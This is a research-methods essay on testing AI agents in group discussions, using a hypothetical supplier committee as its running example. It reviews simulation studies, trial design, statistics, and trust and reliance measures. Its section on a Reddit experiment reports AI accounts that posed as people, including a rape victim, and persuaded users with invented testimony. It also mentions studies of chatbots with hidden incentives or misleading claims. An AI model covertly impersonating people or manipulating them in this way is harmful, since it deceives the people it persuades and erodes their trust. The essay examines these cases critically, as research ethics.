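Each simulated person needs a starting opinion or answer to defend. Chuang and colleagues built a "digital twin" of each participant from a prompt with the person's age, education, politics, religion and occupation, along with their first opinion and their reasons for it. They then added each post and conversation to the twin's memory. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave each agent only an alias, the puzzle, and the answer that one real participant had given before the discussion. Shao withheld the correct answer and the other members' answers. Without an assigned answer,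 the models would have solved the puzzle far more often than people do, and any improvement would have reflected the models' skill.

Whoever speaks first can set the direction of a discussion, so Shao rotated the speaking order between runs. Agents could also pass instead of speaking. A discussion ended when the agents had agreed for two rounds, all passed, or reached a limit based on the length of the human discussions.

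One run shows little because the models' answers vary from run to run. For the committee, a tester might run each condition 20 times and count each run as one observation. Counting the four members separately would exaggerate the evidence because they have influenced each other.

As in tests of the agent alone, the tester should change one thing at a time, such as the agent's rating or its manner. One condition should hide the members' messages from each other. It serves as a baseline, like the no-discussion condition in the incinerator simulation by Zhang and colleagues.

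### How simulated groups compare with real ones

Most checks of simulated people have involved one user and one assistant, as *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks* (2026) points out. The evidence on groups is recent, and much of it is discouraging.

Shao used AI agents to replay 100 real discussions of a logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model, either in chat mode or in a mode that reasons before answering. Among the 45 groups where every human had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended with all members giving the same answer, compared with 85% of the simulated groups in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode.

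Silent members complicate this comparison. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, compared with only 0.2% of the agents. Between 24% and 57% of all the human groups reached full consensus, depending on how Shao scored the silent members. With the 24% figure, the gap for chat mode would be 62 points instead of 34.

Agreement was also a poor sign of a correct answer. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with neutral words such as "maple" and "lantern", 99% of the reasoning groups still agreed, but 74% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

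Much of the agreement in reasoning mode did not depend on discussion. With the original cards, 91% of these groups gave identical answers even when the agents could not see each other's messages. In chat mode, 31% of groups did so with messages hidden and 87% with messages visible. Four simulated committee members are usually copies of one model, so they may all arrive at 70 because the model tends to produce that number. Running the simulation with messages hidden tests whether they would agree without discussion.

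Changing the prompt can partly reduce the problem. An instruction to defend the assigned answer lowered consensus in chat mode from 99% to 82%. Repeating the assigned answer at every turn did not lower it further.

A supplier rating is more like an opinion than a logic puzzle, so the comparison by Chuang and colleagues is closer to the committee's case. Their data cover 2,788 people who discussed 107 disputed topics in 697 groups. On the six-point scale, the spread of private opinions fell by 0.10 in the human groups used for testing and by 0.34 in groups of twins that ran on the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The twins moved towards their partners' opinions as people did, but too strongly. One participant who distrusted the mainstream news started and finished the discussion at 1, the strongest disagreement, while that participant's twin switched sides and finished at 6.

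Training the model on human discussions brought the fall in spread to 0.06, slightly less than in the human groups. The trained model's twin stayed at 1, like the real participant. But such training needs a large set of human discussions, which an organisation usually lacks before a trial.

Simulated agents do not always agree too much. Shao also replayed five classroom discussions about the ethics of using AI in hiring, with 20 students in all, and the agents held on to their opinions more firmly than the students did. Five groups are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason not to correct every simulation by subtracting some agreement.

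Simulated people also tend to vary too little. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) used simulated people to repeat an experiment in which people in a network decide, round after round, whether to cooperate with their neighbours. A Llama 4 model reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the later levelling off. But willingness to cooperate varied widely among the real people and often less among the simulated ones, who also followed different rules in responding to their neighbours. Similarly, a simulated committee could produce a realistic average rating even if its members varied too little and responded to each other unrealistically.

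For someone planning a trial, the most relevant comparison is whether a simulation predicts the effect of a change. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, examined an experiment in which groups of five had to pool facts that only some of them knew. In the human groups, an AI facilitator raised the number of facts that came up by 2.9 out of 30. With language models as the five members, the effect depended on the model:

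| Who the five members were | Effect of the facilitator |
|---|---|
| People | +2.9 facts |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +1.0 |
| Qwen | +1.4 |
| Mistral | −1.8 |

Two models got the direction of the human effect right but underestimated its size, and the third got the direction wrong. Sonnet could not have matched the human result, because its groups already mentioned 27.2 of the 30 facts without a facilitator. The human effect is also uncertain because there were 70 human groups per condition, so no number of simulated runs could confirm a match closer than 1.33 facts.

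Shao and colleagues also show that a close match may mean little when the human effects are small. They reanalyzed GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments and found that it matched 58 of 156 effects to within a fifth of a standard deviation. Always predicting "no effect" would have matched 42 of those 58. The other 16 are better evidence of skill, since a model that did not respond to the treatments at all would have produced only about 1.6 of them.

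In another test, they gave Sonnet the profiles of survey respondents and a message about how many Americans support action against global warming. The message barely changed people's intentions to speak up, and Sonnet reproduced that result. But the message shifted people's beliefs about what others think by 0.351 standard deviations, and Sonnet's simulated answers by 0.065, less than a fifth as much. If they had checked only intentions, the simulation would have looked accurate.

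The evidence that simulations can rank options is more encouraging. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers validate such simulations, describes an experiment in which people led teams of AI agents and, separately, teams of humans. Leaders who did well with one kind of team tended to do well with the other (correlation 0.81). This suggests that simulated members can help to sort better options from worse ones. It does not show that agents can replace everyone in a group, because the leaders were real people with both kinds of team.

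### The unreliable robot that people trusted most

An older type of simulation uses numerical rules instead of language models, as the formulas for the committee do. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) simulates five people and five robots working on tasks together. Each simulated person has a trust level from 0 to 100, which changes as robots succeed, fail or send messages. Kalluri ran each of five scenarios 50 times. The unreliable robots, with a reliability of 40%, ended with the highest trust, 73.2, although teams completed only 33% of their tasks successfully. Kalluri describes this as dangerous overtrust. The most reliable robots ended with the lowest trust, 38.2.

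The starting values suggest a simpler explanation:

| Scenario | Robot reliability | Trust at start | Trust at end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | +3.2 |
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | +8.6 |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61.4 | +11.4 |
| Optimal | 82% | 50 | 62.6 | +12.6 |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | +18.2 |

Kalluri set starting trust at 70 for the people with the unreliable robots and at 20 for the people with the most reliable robots. The unreliable robots gained the least trust and the most reliable ones gained the most. Reliability may not be the only cause of this difference, because the scenarios also differ in how openly and how often the robots communicate, and trust that starts at 20 has more room to rise. But when Kalluri varied reliability alone, higher reliability led to higher trust, and it affected trust more than any of the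 other seven settings did.

It is still odd that trust rose with robots that fail more often than they succeed. In the model, a failure has 1.5 times the effect of a success, so at 40% reliability, failures should lower trust more than twice as much as successes raise it. But total losses were only about half of total gains. Presumably other rules, such as the one that lets robots' messages raise trust, account for the difference. Kalluri credits trust-building and repair mechanisms that stay active throughout a run.

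The high final trust therefore comes from the model's settings and rules and is not a finding about people. Comparison with human data gives the model little support. Kalluri checked eight correlations against a pooled analysis of human–robot experiments, and four fell within the published ranges. These four matches are not fully independent, because Kalluri had also used that analysis to set some of the model's rates. Nobody has tested the model's predictions on real teams. An easy first check would be to rerun the simulation of unreliable robots with a starting trust of 50.

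The model gives a reason to test whether people who begin with high trust in an agent keep that trust after the agent starts to fail.

### What a simulation may decide

The comparisons with human groups show roughly how wrong a simulation can be. Simulated effects have been a fifth of the human effect, a third of it, more than three times as large, or in the opposite direction. Because simulations can overstate or understate an effect, no correction factor can turn simulated points into human ones. Before acting on a simulated result, an organisation should ask whether its decision would still be right if the simulation were that far off.

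Choosing which conditions to try usually passes this test. Suppose the committee's organisers have twelve versions of the agent and can test only three with people. In simulated meetings, five versions abandon their rating in the first round and two repeat themselves until the discussion stops. Dropping those seven is reasonable because the faults are in the agent, and the same software would join the real meeting. Choosing among the other five is less certain because it depends on how the simulated people react. The organisers could keep the versions that do well across several models playing the people. If the models give opposite directions for an effect, as they did for the facilitator, the organisers should leave the question to the trial with people. A mistake at this stage might exclude a good version, but it would not put a harmful one into use.

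A simulation can also expose faults in the trial's design. If the simulated members rate the supplier at 95 before the agent speaks, an agent that argues for a higher score can barely raise it, and the organisers may need a less impressive supplier. They should also check the starting score with a few people, since real members may start lower.

A simulation should not be used to predict how far people will move. If simulated members move 15 points towards the agent, real ones might move 3 points or 45, or move away from it. A simulation should not be used to choose the number of groups for the trial either. The number needed to detect a given effect grows with the square of how much groups vary, so if real groups vary twice as much as simulated ones, the trial needs four times as many groups as the simulation suggests.

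## Designing a trial with human groups, in the laboratory and at work

Once simulation has narrowed the committee's agent to three versions, the organisers can test those with people. They have to decide what to compare the agent with, what to vary at random, what to tell people, what to ask them and how long to let them talk.

### The comparison group

Suppose committees with the agent end at an average rating of 50, while committees of four people on their own end at 42 (both numbers are invented). The agent may have caused the 8-point gap simply by adding a fifth voice, which makes disagreement easier. Its arguments might also have worked just as well coming from a person, or from a sheet of paper. Each explanation needs its own comparison:

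| Comparison committee | What a gap between it and the agent's committee shows |
|---|---|
| Four people | The effect of adding the agent, whatever the cause |
| Four people and a fifth who argues for 80 | Whether an agent moves people more or less than a person does |
| Four people and a tool that displays 80 with reasons, then stays silent | What the agent adds by staying in the discussion |

An organisation that only has to decide whether to use the agent needs to compare only committees of four people with and without it. If the organisation could bring in a consultant instead, it also needs to test committees with a fifth person in place of the agent. That person should be given the agent's arguments to work from. Otherwise, a difference in results could come from the arguments rather than from whether a person or an AI made them.

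Some trials replace people with agents. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025), for example, kept every group at three members and replaced one or two of the people with agents. That design shows the effect of replacing a colleague. The supplier committee would learn less from it because the committee is adding an agent and keeping all its members.

### What to assign at random

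Researchers can randomise whether an agent is present, how many there are, how they behave and what they argue for (the assigned lean). Yan and colleagues varied the first three together in an experiment on 905 people in 572 groups, using supportive and contrarian agents. Three tasks and six kinds of group gave 18 combinations, some with only 29 or 30 people. Groups with two agents had only one human, so the number of agents and the number of people changed together. To test the effect of a second agent, the supplier committee should keep all four people and add the agent to the group.

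The organisers should assign each committee as a whole to one version of the agent, because everyone in a committee reads what the agent writes. Drawing lots separately within each department also helps ensure that one version doesn't end up with all the engineers.

Random assignment supports causal conclusions only for the comparisons that researchers randomise. If committees that question the agent closely end up with better ratings, the questioning may have helped, or careful committees may both question more and judge better.

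### Telling people, and asking them

If the chair will tell people at work that a member of the group is an AI agent, the trial should tell its participants too. An effect that depends on people mistaking the agent for a human colleague may vanish once they know. To measure the effect of telling them, researchers can use the same agent in every group and randomise whether people are told what it is.

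Hiding the agent may not work. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) paired people with either a person or an agent and revealed which only afterwards. Of those with an agent, 94.5% recognised it, but only 57.4% of those with a human partner thought their partner was human. Real suspicion was probably lower than these figures suggest, because Ju and Aral counted anyone who chose the middle of the scale as suspecting an AI. Still, the secrecy made some people doubt a human partner. They may not behave as they would with a known colleague, which weakens the human pairs as a comparison.

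Each person should give a rating alone before the discussion and again afterwards, as in the experiment by Yan and colleagues, because a rating given aloud reflects both what people believe and what they are willing to say in front of the others. But Deutsch and Gerard found that students who wrote down their answer first yielded far less to the group, so a trial that collects first ratings may underestimate the agent's influence in an ordinary meeting. The organisers could skip the first rating in half of the committees, chosen at random, and check whether the final ratings differ. With enough committees, random assignment makes the comparison fair even without a first rating, but the first rating makes it more precise and shows whose ratings changed.

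### How long a trial should last

Yan and colleagues gave their groups ten minutes. A session that short can measure people's first reaction to an agent's arguments, but it doesn't give them time to learn how often the agent is wrong. In the averaging model, committees whose ratings would eventually settle at 50 and at 80 were only three points apart after three rounds of discussion. A better trial would have the committee rate different suppliers over several meetings, including some that the agent rates very inaccurately, and would collect private ratings again some weeks after the last meeting.

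Longer trials are possible. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes one in which researchers told participants in advance how long it would last and when they would be paid. The researchers also built a system that alerted them at once to unsafe conversations. In a trial this long, some participants will drop out and the supplier may update the model partway through, so the organisers should record who leaves each condition and fix the model's version.

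### Why the group is the unit of analysis

Members of a group hear the same arguments and influence each other, so their answers resemble one another. The within-group correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 when the answers of two members are no more alike than those of two people from different groups, and 1 when all members of a group give the same answer.

Suppose individual answers have variance σ² and each group has *m* members. If the members were independent, the average of a group would have variance σ²/m. With correlated answers, it has variance

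(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The extra term is there because each member shares some variation with each of the other m − 1. Statisticians call the part in square brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of people by it gives the number of independent people who would provide the same information. For 300 people in groups of three, with a within-group correlation of 0.2:

300 / (1 + 2 × 0.2) = 300 / 1.4 ≈ 214

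An analyst who treats the 300 as independent will underestimate the uncertainty by a factor of √1.4, or about 1.18. If the agent has no effect, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time will then give one about 10% of the time.

The loss grows with the size of the groups and with the correlation:

| 300 people in groups of | Within-group correlation | Equivalent independent people |
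|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 214 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 188 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 107 |
| 4 | 1 | 75 |

A committee could realistically match the bottom row, because discussion tends to bring opinions closer together. If all four members leave with the same rating, 75 committees provide only 75 independent observations. A correlation of 0.2 may be realistic for ratings before the meeting but much too low for ratings after it. The organisers should estimate the correlation from a pilot with human groups, because simulated groups often agree too much.

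The same arithmetic gives the size of the trial. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. The standard formula asks for about 63 independent people in each condition. Committees of four with a correlation of 0.2 have a design effect of 1.6, which raises that to about 100 people, or 26 committees. Three versions of the agent and one comparison group would take 104 committees. To detect a 5-point effect, they would need about four times as many. (These inputs are invented too.)

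Some outcomes have only one value per group, such as the rating a committee reports or the strength of its consensus. For those, the sample size is the number of groups.

### Pairs and AI at Procter & Gamble

Between May and July 2024, 826 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble took part in one-day online workshops, where they developed ideas for real problems in their own business units. The first version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) covers 776 of them. The final version, published in *Organization Science* in June 2026, covers the 791 whom the researchers assigned at random.

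Some employees worked alone and others in pairs made up of a commercial specialist and a research and development specialist. In half of the conditions, employees had an AI tool built on GPT-4 (some people in July had GPT-4o) and an hour of training in how to use it. On average, more than three experts scored each solution from 1 to 10 without knowing which condition it came from.

| Condition | People | Solutions | Quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI |
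|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 154 | 0 |
| Pair | 230 | 115 | 0.24 |
| One person with AI | 155 | 155 | 0.37 |
| Pair with AI | 252 | 126 | 0.39 |

Because each pair handed in one solution, 791 people produced 550 observations, and the researchers rightly analysed the data that way.

The paper takes its title from the finding that one person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. The committee already has its people and is thinking of adding an agent, so the comparison between pairs with and without AI is more relevant to it. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Pairs with AI were also 9.2 percentage points more likely than a lone person without AI to produce a solution in the top tenth, but their lead over pairs without AI was again not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence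 that AI helps someone working alone, but its evidence that AI improves a team is weak.

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, pairs without AI tended to submit either a technical solution or a commercial one, while solutions from pairs with AI were more evenly spread between the two. The paper suggests that AI kept one partner from dominating. That may be right, but nobody recorded what each partner wanted before they talked. The same pattern would appear if both partners had accepted a balanced draft from the AI, and a substantial share of the people with AI kept more than 75% of the AI's text in their final solution.

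The step in which people chose between ideas may matter more for a committee that has to judge suppliers. Everyone wrote five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their highest-rated idea about half of the time, compared with roughly 37% in the conditions with AI. The final solutions were still better with AI because the ideas were better. A committee rating a supplier only makes a judgment, so it would have no better ideas to make up for a worse choice. The evidence that AI made people choose worse is weak, though, because the analysis was exploratory and people may not have used the AI when choosing.

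People working with AI also reported a larger rise in enthusiasm, energy and excitement during the task. The questions did not cover how partners regarded each other, and one day is too short to tell whether the excitement lasts. The pairs were mostly strangers from the same company, working together online. The company also gave money to the Harvard institute involved in the research. The AI answered only when people prompted it, so it was closer to a tool than a teammate.

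### People paired with agents that could act

The agent in Ju and Aral's experiment was closer to a colleague. On Pairit, a platform they built for the experiment, each person shared a workspace and a chat with one partner, either another person or a GPT-4o agent. The agent could send messages, rewrite text, and choose or generate images. Every ten seconds the software prompted it to act or wait. Only people could submit finished work.

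In October 2024, 2,234 people from an online panel in the United States spent 40 minutes making advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Of these, 1,258 worked with an agent and 976 with a person. They made 11,024 advertisements, which 1,168 other people rated.

| Measure | People with an agent, compared with people with a human partner |
|---|---|
| Advertisements per person | 50% more |
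| Messages sent per person | 56% more |
| Share of messages about the task | 24% higher |
| Direct edits to the text | 73% fewer |
| Rated quality of text (1 to 7) | 0.32 points higher |
| Rated quality of images (1 to 7) | 0.14 points lower |
| Variety of the texts | Lower |

The 50% difference is per person. The totals imply about 5.8 advertisements for each person with an agent and 3.8 for each person with a human partner, so a human pair made about 7.6. An agent therefore added less to a team's output than a second person did. No one in the experiment worked alone, so the agent may even have added nothing. Ju and Aral acknowledge this gap and point to other research in which AI raised the output of individuals.

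Dropout also differed between the human pairs and the pairs with an agent. Ju and Aral excluded 83 human pairs, 14% of the total, because one partner left or ran out of time. An agent never leaves, so the people in the remaining human pairs may have been more diligent than the people paired with agents.

Ju and Aral tested about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X in January and February 2025. X showed them 4.9 million times and recorded 7,546 clicks. Click rates, cost per click and the time people spent reading the report did not differ significantly between the two kinds of team. However, each additional point in the rating of an advertisement's text was associated with about 3.5% more clicks. Ju and Aral infer that agents raised the click rate by about 1% through better text. Only about 0.14% of showings led to a click, so that would be one or two extra clicks per 100,000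 showings. This inference is less secure than the main comparison because the experiment did not randomize text quality.

The same caution applies to advice about how to talk to an agent. People who sent their agent a larger share of task messages produced better-rated advertisements, whereas in human pairs social messages were associated with higher output. Ju and Aral describe these links as correlational. People who are good at the task may write to an agent more briskly, so a trial in which some people were told to be brisk would be a fairer test.

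The experiment recorded how people worked with an agent, down to single keystrokes, but it included no survey of their opinions before or after. Each team with an agent had only one human, so there were no relations among people for the agent to change and no group opinion to track.

### The undisclosed accounts on Reddit

An experiment on the discussion site Reddit looked for changes of opinion among people who had not agreed to take part. In the forum r/changemyview, users post a view and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, at least in part. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there while posing as ordinary users.

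Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply, which they assigned to posts at random. For the first, the language models saw only the post. For the second, the models also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 of the author's earlier posts and comments. The third used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the software generated 16 replies, and a model picked the best through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the chosen reply for harmful content.

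The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. After excluding deleted posts, the researchers had 478 to analyse. Replies based only on the post received a delta 17% of the time, personalised replies 18%, and replies from the specially trained model 9%. Ordinary users' direct replies received one about 3% of the time.

Random assignment supports a comparison among the three kinds of reply, which suggests that the guessed profiles added little. The comparison with people is much weaker, because the researchers chose which posts to answer, lost more than half of them, and posted only the best of 16 drafts. Some accounts also claimed made-up experiences, so false testimony may account for part of the persuasion. A delta is also given publicly, and may not match what the person who gave it privately believes a week later.

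The forum's moderators told its users about the experiment in late April 2025. Their statement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum bans undisclosed AI, and the moderators would have refused permission if asked. They objected that the researchers had profiled users and had switched, without a new review, from the "values based arguments" that the ethics commission had authorised to personalised ones.

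Other researchers also criticized the experiment. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, asked whether users could still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could work if they couldn't. The Zurich researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

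The university's responsibility is unclear. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university's ethics committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging" in April 2024 and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow Reddit's rules. The university says that the lead researcher left that September and began the study only afterwards. But the moderators report that the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, judged the risks minimal and saw no reason to suppress the results.

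Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers apologised and took the draft offline, and the university told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish. The comments remain available to others, and *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses their persuasive tactics without repeating the experiment.

### Consent, deception and debriefing

The best argument for deception is that people behave differently when they know what a study is testing. Swissinfo cites the psychologists Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who argue that some research on misinformation would be impossible without deception. Another argument is that covert bots already exist, and platforms can defend against them better if someone has measured what they do. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum instead. That avoids the harm, but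 researchers can't tell from an archive whether the person who wrote a post would have changed their mind.

However, people cannot weigh a risk they have not heard of. Individual consent also does not cover every harm, since readers who never replied to the Zurich accounts still lost some of their reason to trust the forum. The scientific benefit of concealment can also be smaller than it looks, because many people in Ju and Aral's human pairs suspected their partner was an AI, though nobody had mentioned the possibility beforehand.

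How serious a deception is depends largely on what researchers hide and from whom. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), accounts gave awards to Reddit users without their consent. The researchers considered the deception mild and planned to debrief people through a public post, because they expected users would hardly remember a single award. An award is much less intrusive than a made-up account of rape, but a public post will still miss many of those users.

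Several other experiments kept the realism and obtained consent. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), researchers showed volunteers a simulated Reddit page, so nothing reached the real community. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes a study in which people agreed to talk to a chatbot without knowing that it had a hidden incentive. The researchers ruled out extreme topics and revealed the incentive at the end. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the researchers did not hide the AI. They warned people that some information might be inaccurate, and afterwards corrected the AI's claims for those it had tried to mislead.

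Labels should appear where people read the argument, because partial disclosure is less reliable. In *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), researchers identified their accounts as research bots in the profiles but not in each comment, and they acknowledge that some users may not have noticed.

In the supplier committee's trial, the researchers may need to hide only the agent's assigned position. The consent form can explain that one participant is an AI agent, that it may argue for a position the researchers chose, and that they will reveal this position afterwards. The debriefing should name the position, correct any false statements and let people withdraw their data, as participants could in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026).

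A workplace trial needs two further precautions. Employees must be able to refuse to take part without their manager finding out. The committee should rate an invented supplier or one from a closed contract, because an agent with a randomly assigned position could otherwise cause a real company to lose business.

### Signs of a weak study

Some faults are visible before a reader reaches the results:

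- The study has few groups, so one unusual committee can change the result.
- It tests only one model, however many people take part.
- The model is outdated. Both field experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and the Procter & Gamble trial reached its journal two years after the workshops.
- All the participants are students. They may have less experience of the task than a purchasing committee, and less to lose from a bad decision.
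- It relies on self-report. At Procter & Gamble, people with AI produced better solutions but were 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect theirs to be in the top tenth.
- Sessions last minutes, as they did for Yan and colleagues (ten) and for Ju and Aral (forty).

Testing an outdated model is the hardest fault to avoid, because models change faster than researchers can recruit participants, analyse results and publish. Researchers can reduce the problem by releasing their instructions, tasks and transcripts. An organisation could then put its current agent into the recorded meetings and see whether it argues as the old one did. If it argues very differently, the estimate of the old agent's effect on people is a poor guide to the new one's, and the organisation needs at least a small new trial.

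## Measuring trust and matching it to the agent's reliability

After a trial meeting, the organisers could use a tested questionnaire to ask the four committee members how much they trust the agent. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how well people use AI, describes a 12-item trust scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when researchers changed how trustworthy a system was, and scores on the short form predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. But the organisers also need to know whether the members followed the agent when it was right and ignored it when it was wrong, which a trust score doesn't measure.

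### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) uses a chain that the researchers Lee and See described in 2004, in which beliefs about a machine shape a person's attitude to it, the attitude shapes their intentions, and the intentions shape their actions. A trust questionnaire measures the attitude, but other things can intervene between the attitude and the action, such as a deadline or the lack of anyone else to ask.

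Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more. They doubted AI's accuracy but used it because it was easier to approach and always available. One student said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

People can also report trust in an agent without relying on it. A member who rates the supplier at 80 and then hears the agent give the same rating may call the agent excellent without having relied on its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice and concludes that trust scores do not show whether people rely on the advice when they should. A questionnaire is still useful for finding out whether the members would accept the agent at their next meeting.

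### What people do with advice

Researchers mostly measure reliance with the judge-advisor system, a set-up first developed to study advice between people. The "judge" answers a question, sees the advisor's answer and then gives a final answer. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered before they saw the AI's advice.

When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

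weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A committee member who moves from 40 to 50 after the agent says 80 has a weight of advice of 10/40, or 0.25. Ignoring the advice scores 0 and adopting it fully scores 1. In the averaging model, where the people settle at 50, this weight is the agent's share of the final opinion, a number the model itself could not supply. In a real meeting, though, colleagues may account for some of the 10 points, and only a comparison with committees that have no agent can separate their influence from the agent's.

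The measure works poorly when the first answer is close to the advice. A member who goes from 78 to 82 after the agent advises 80 gets a weight of 2, and the formula divides by zero for a member who started at 80. The organisers should decide before the trial how to treat such cases.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives two measures for questions with a fixed set of answers. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer.

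All three measures describe how much people rely on advice, but none shows whether they were right to.

### One hundred cases

Suppose one person answers 100 yes/no questions about suppliers, such as whether each will deliver on time, and sees the agent's answer before giving a final one. (These numbers are invented.)

| Before the advice | Cases | What the person does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
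| Both are right | 56 | Keeps the answer | 56 |
| Only the agent is right | 24 | Switches in 18 | 18 |
| Only the person is right | 14 | Holds in 7 | 7 |
| Both are wrong | 6 | Keeps the answer | 0 |

The final score is 81. The person alone would have scored 70 and the agent alone 80. Someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would have scored 94, since both the person and the agent are wrong in the last six cases.

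Two rates describe how well the person used the advice. When only the agent was right, the person switched to its answer in 18 of 24 cases, a relative AI reliance of 75%. When only the person was right, they kept their own answer in 7 of 14 cases, a relative self-reliance of 50%. The other six cases in the first group are underreliance, and the other seven in the second are overreliance. Ten of the 22 experiments used these rates, which Raees and Papangelis trace to a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues.

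The simpler counts leave out most of this. The person switched in 25 of the 38 disagreements, a switch fraction of 66%. Switching 25 times could have given a final score as low as 67 or as high as 93, depending on which cases the person switched in. Someone who switched equally often but at random would average about 77, so this person's judgment about when to switch raised the score by around four cases.

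The two rates also show why more trust is a poor goal. Suppose training makes the person more willing to follow the agent, and they now switch to its answer in 22 of the 24 cases where only the agent is right, but keep their own in just 3 of the 14 where only the agent is wrong. Trust and reliance have both increased, but the score is still 81.

An older measure of overreliance counts how many of the agent's wrong answers the person also gives as their final answer. Here that is 13 out of 20, or 65%. But in six of those 13 cases, the person had made the same mistake before seeing any advice, so the agent did not mislead them.

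Estimating these rates takes a lot of data, because they use only the cases where one party was right and the other wrong. With 7 holds in 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 23% to 77%. The better the agent, the fewer of these cases a trial will produce. Researchers often get more of them by showing people far more errors than a good system would make, but the results then reflect how people treat a bad system.

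### Learning to discount an agent's confidence

An agent can help people decide when to switch by stating how confident it is. Language models tend to be overconfident, so it matters whether people can learn to correct for this. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested 200 people on 50 rounds each. In each round, a person watched moving dots for one second, saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could improve only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. After each round, they found out whether they had judged correctly.

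The AI was right half of the time in all four conditions. What differed was the confidence it stated when right and when wrong:

| What the AI's confidence was like | People's accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (usually above 50% when right, below when wrong) | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI that exaggerated or understated its confidence about as well as they learned to read the standard AI. They had much more trouble learning to read an AI whose confidence was reversed. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of people with this AI were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% in the other conditions.

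Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that turns the AI's stated confidence, c, into the chance, v, that the person gives it of being right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Someone who takes the AI at its word has b = 0 and w = 1. A higher b means more trust whatever the AI says, and w measures how much the person uses its stated confidence. At the start, people gave the AI about a 65% chance of being right when it claimed 50%. By the end, the average values for people with the overconfident AI imply a chance of about 13%. Those who failed to learn the reversed scale ended with w close to zero, which means they had stopped using the AI's confidence but had not started to use it in reverse.

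This setting was easy to learn in. The AI's confidence levels for right and wrong answers were so far apart that a perfect observer could have judged it correctly 97% of the time, and feedback was immediate. A committee might rate ten suppliers a year and find out much later how each turned out. Its members probably won't learn the agent's habits from experience alone, so a record of the agent's past confidence next to the actual results would give them a better start. Unlike the people watching dots, though, they would have their own opinions to check the agent against.

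### More detail, less checking

A language model's confidence can vary from one step of an answer to the next, which a single score for the whole answer doesn't show. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed information about uncertainty makes people more careful. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. Each person saw either no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or the text with uncertain words shaded red. Everyone could follow links in the answer or search the web.

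Scores for each step led people to check less. They clicked links on an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who were shown no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Word-by-word shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and the increase was about six points whether the AI was right or wrong. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups and did not differ significantly.

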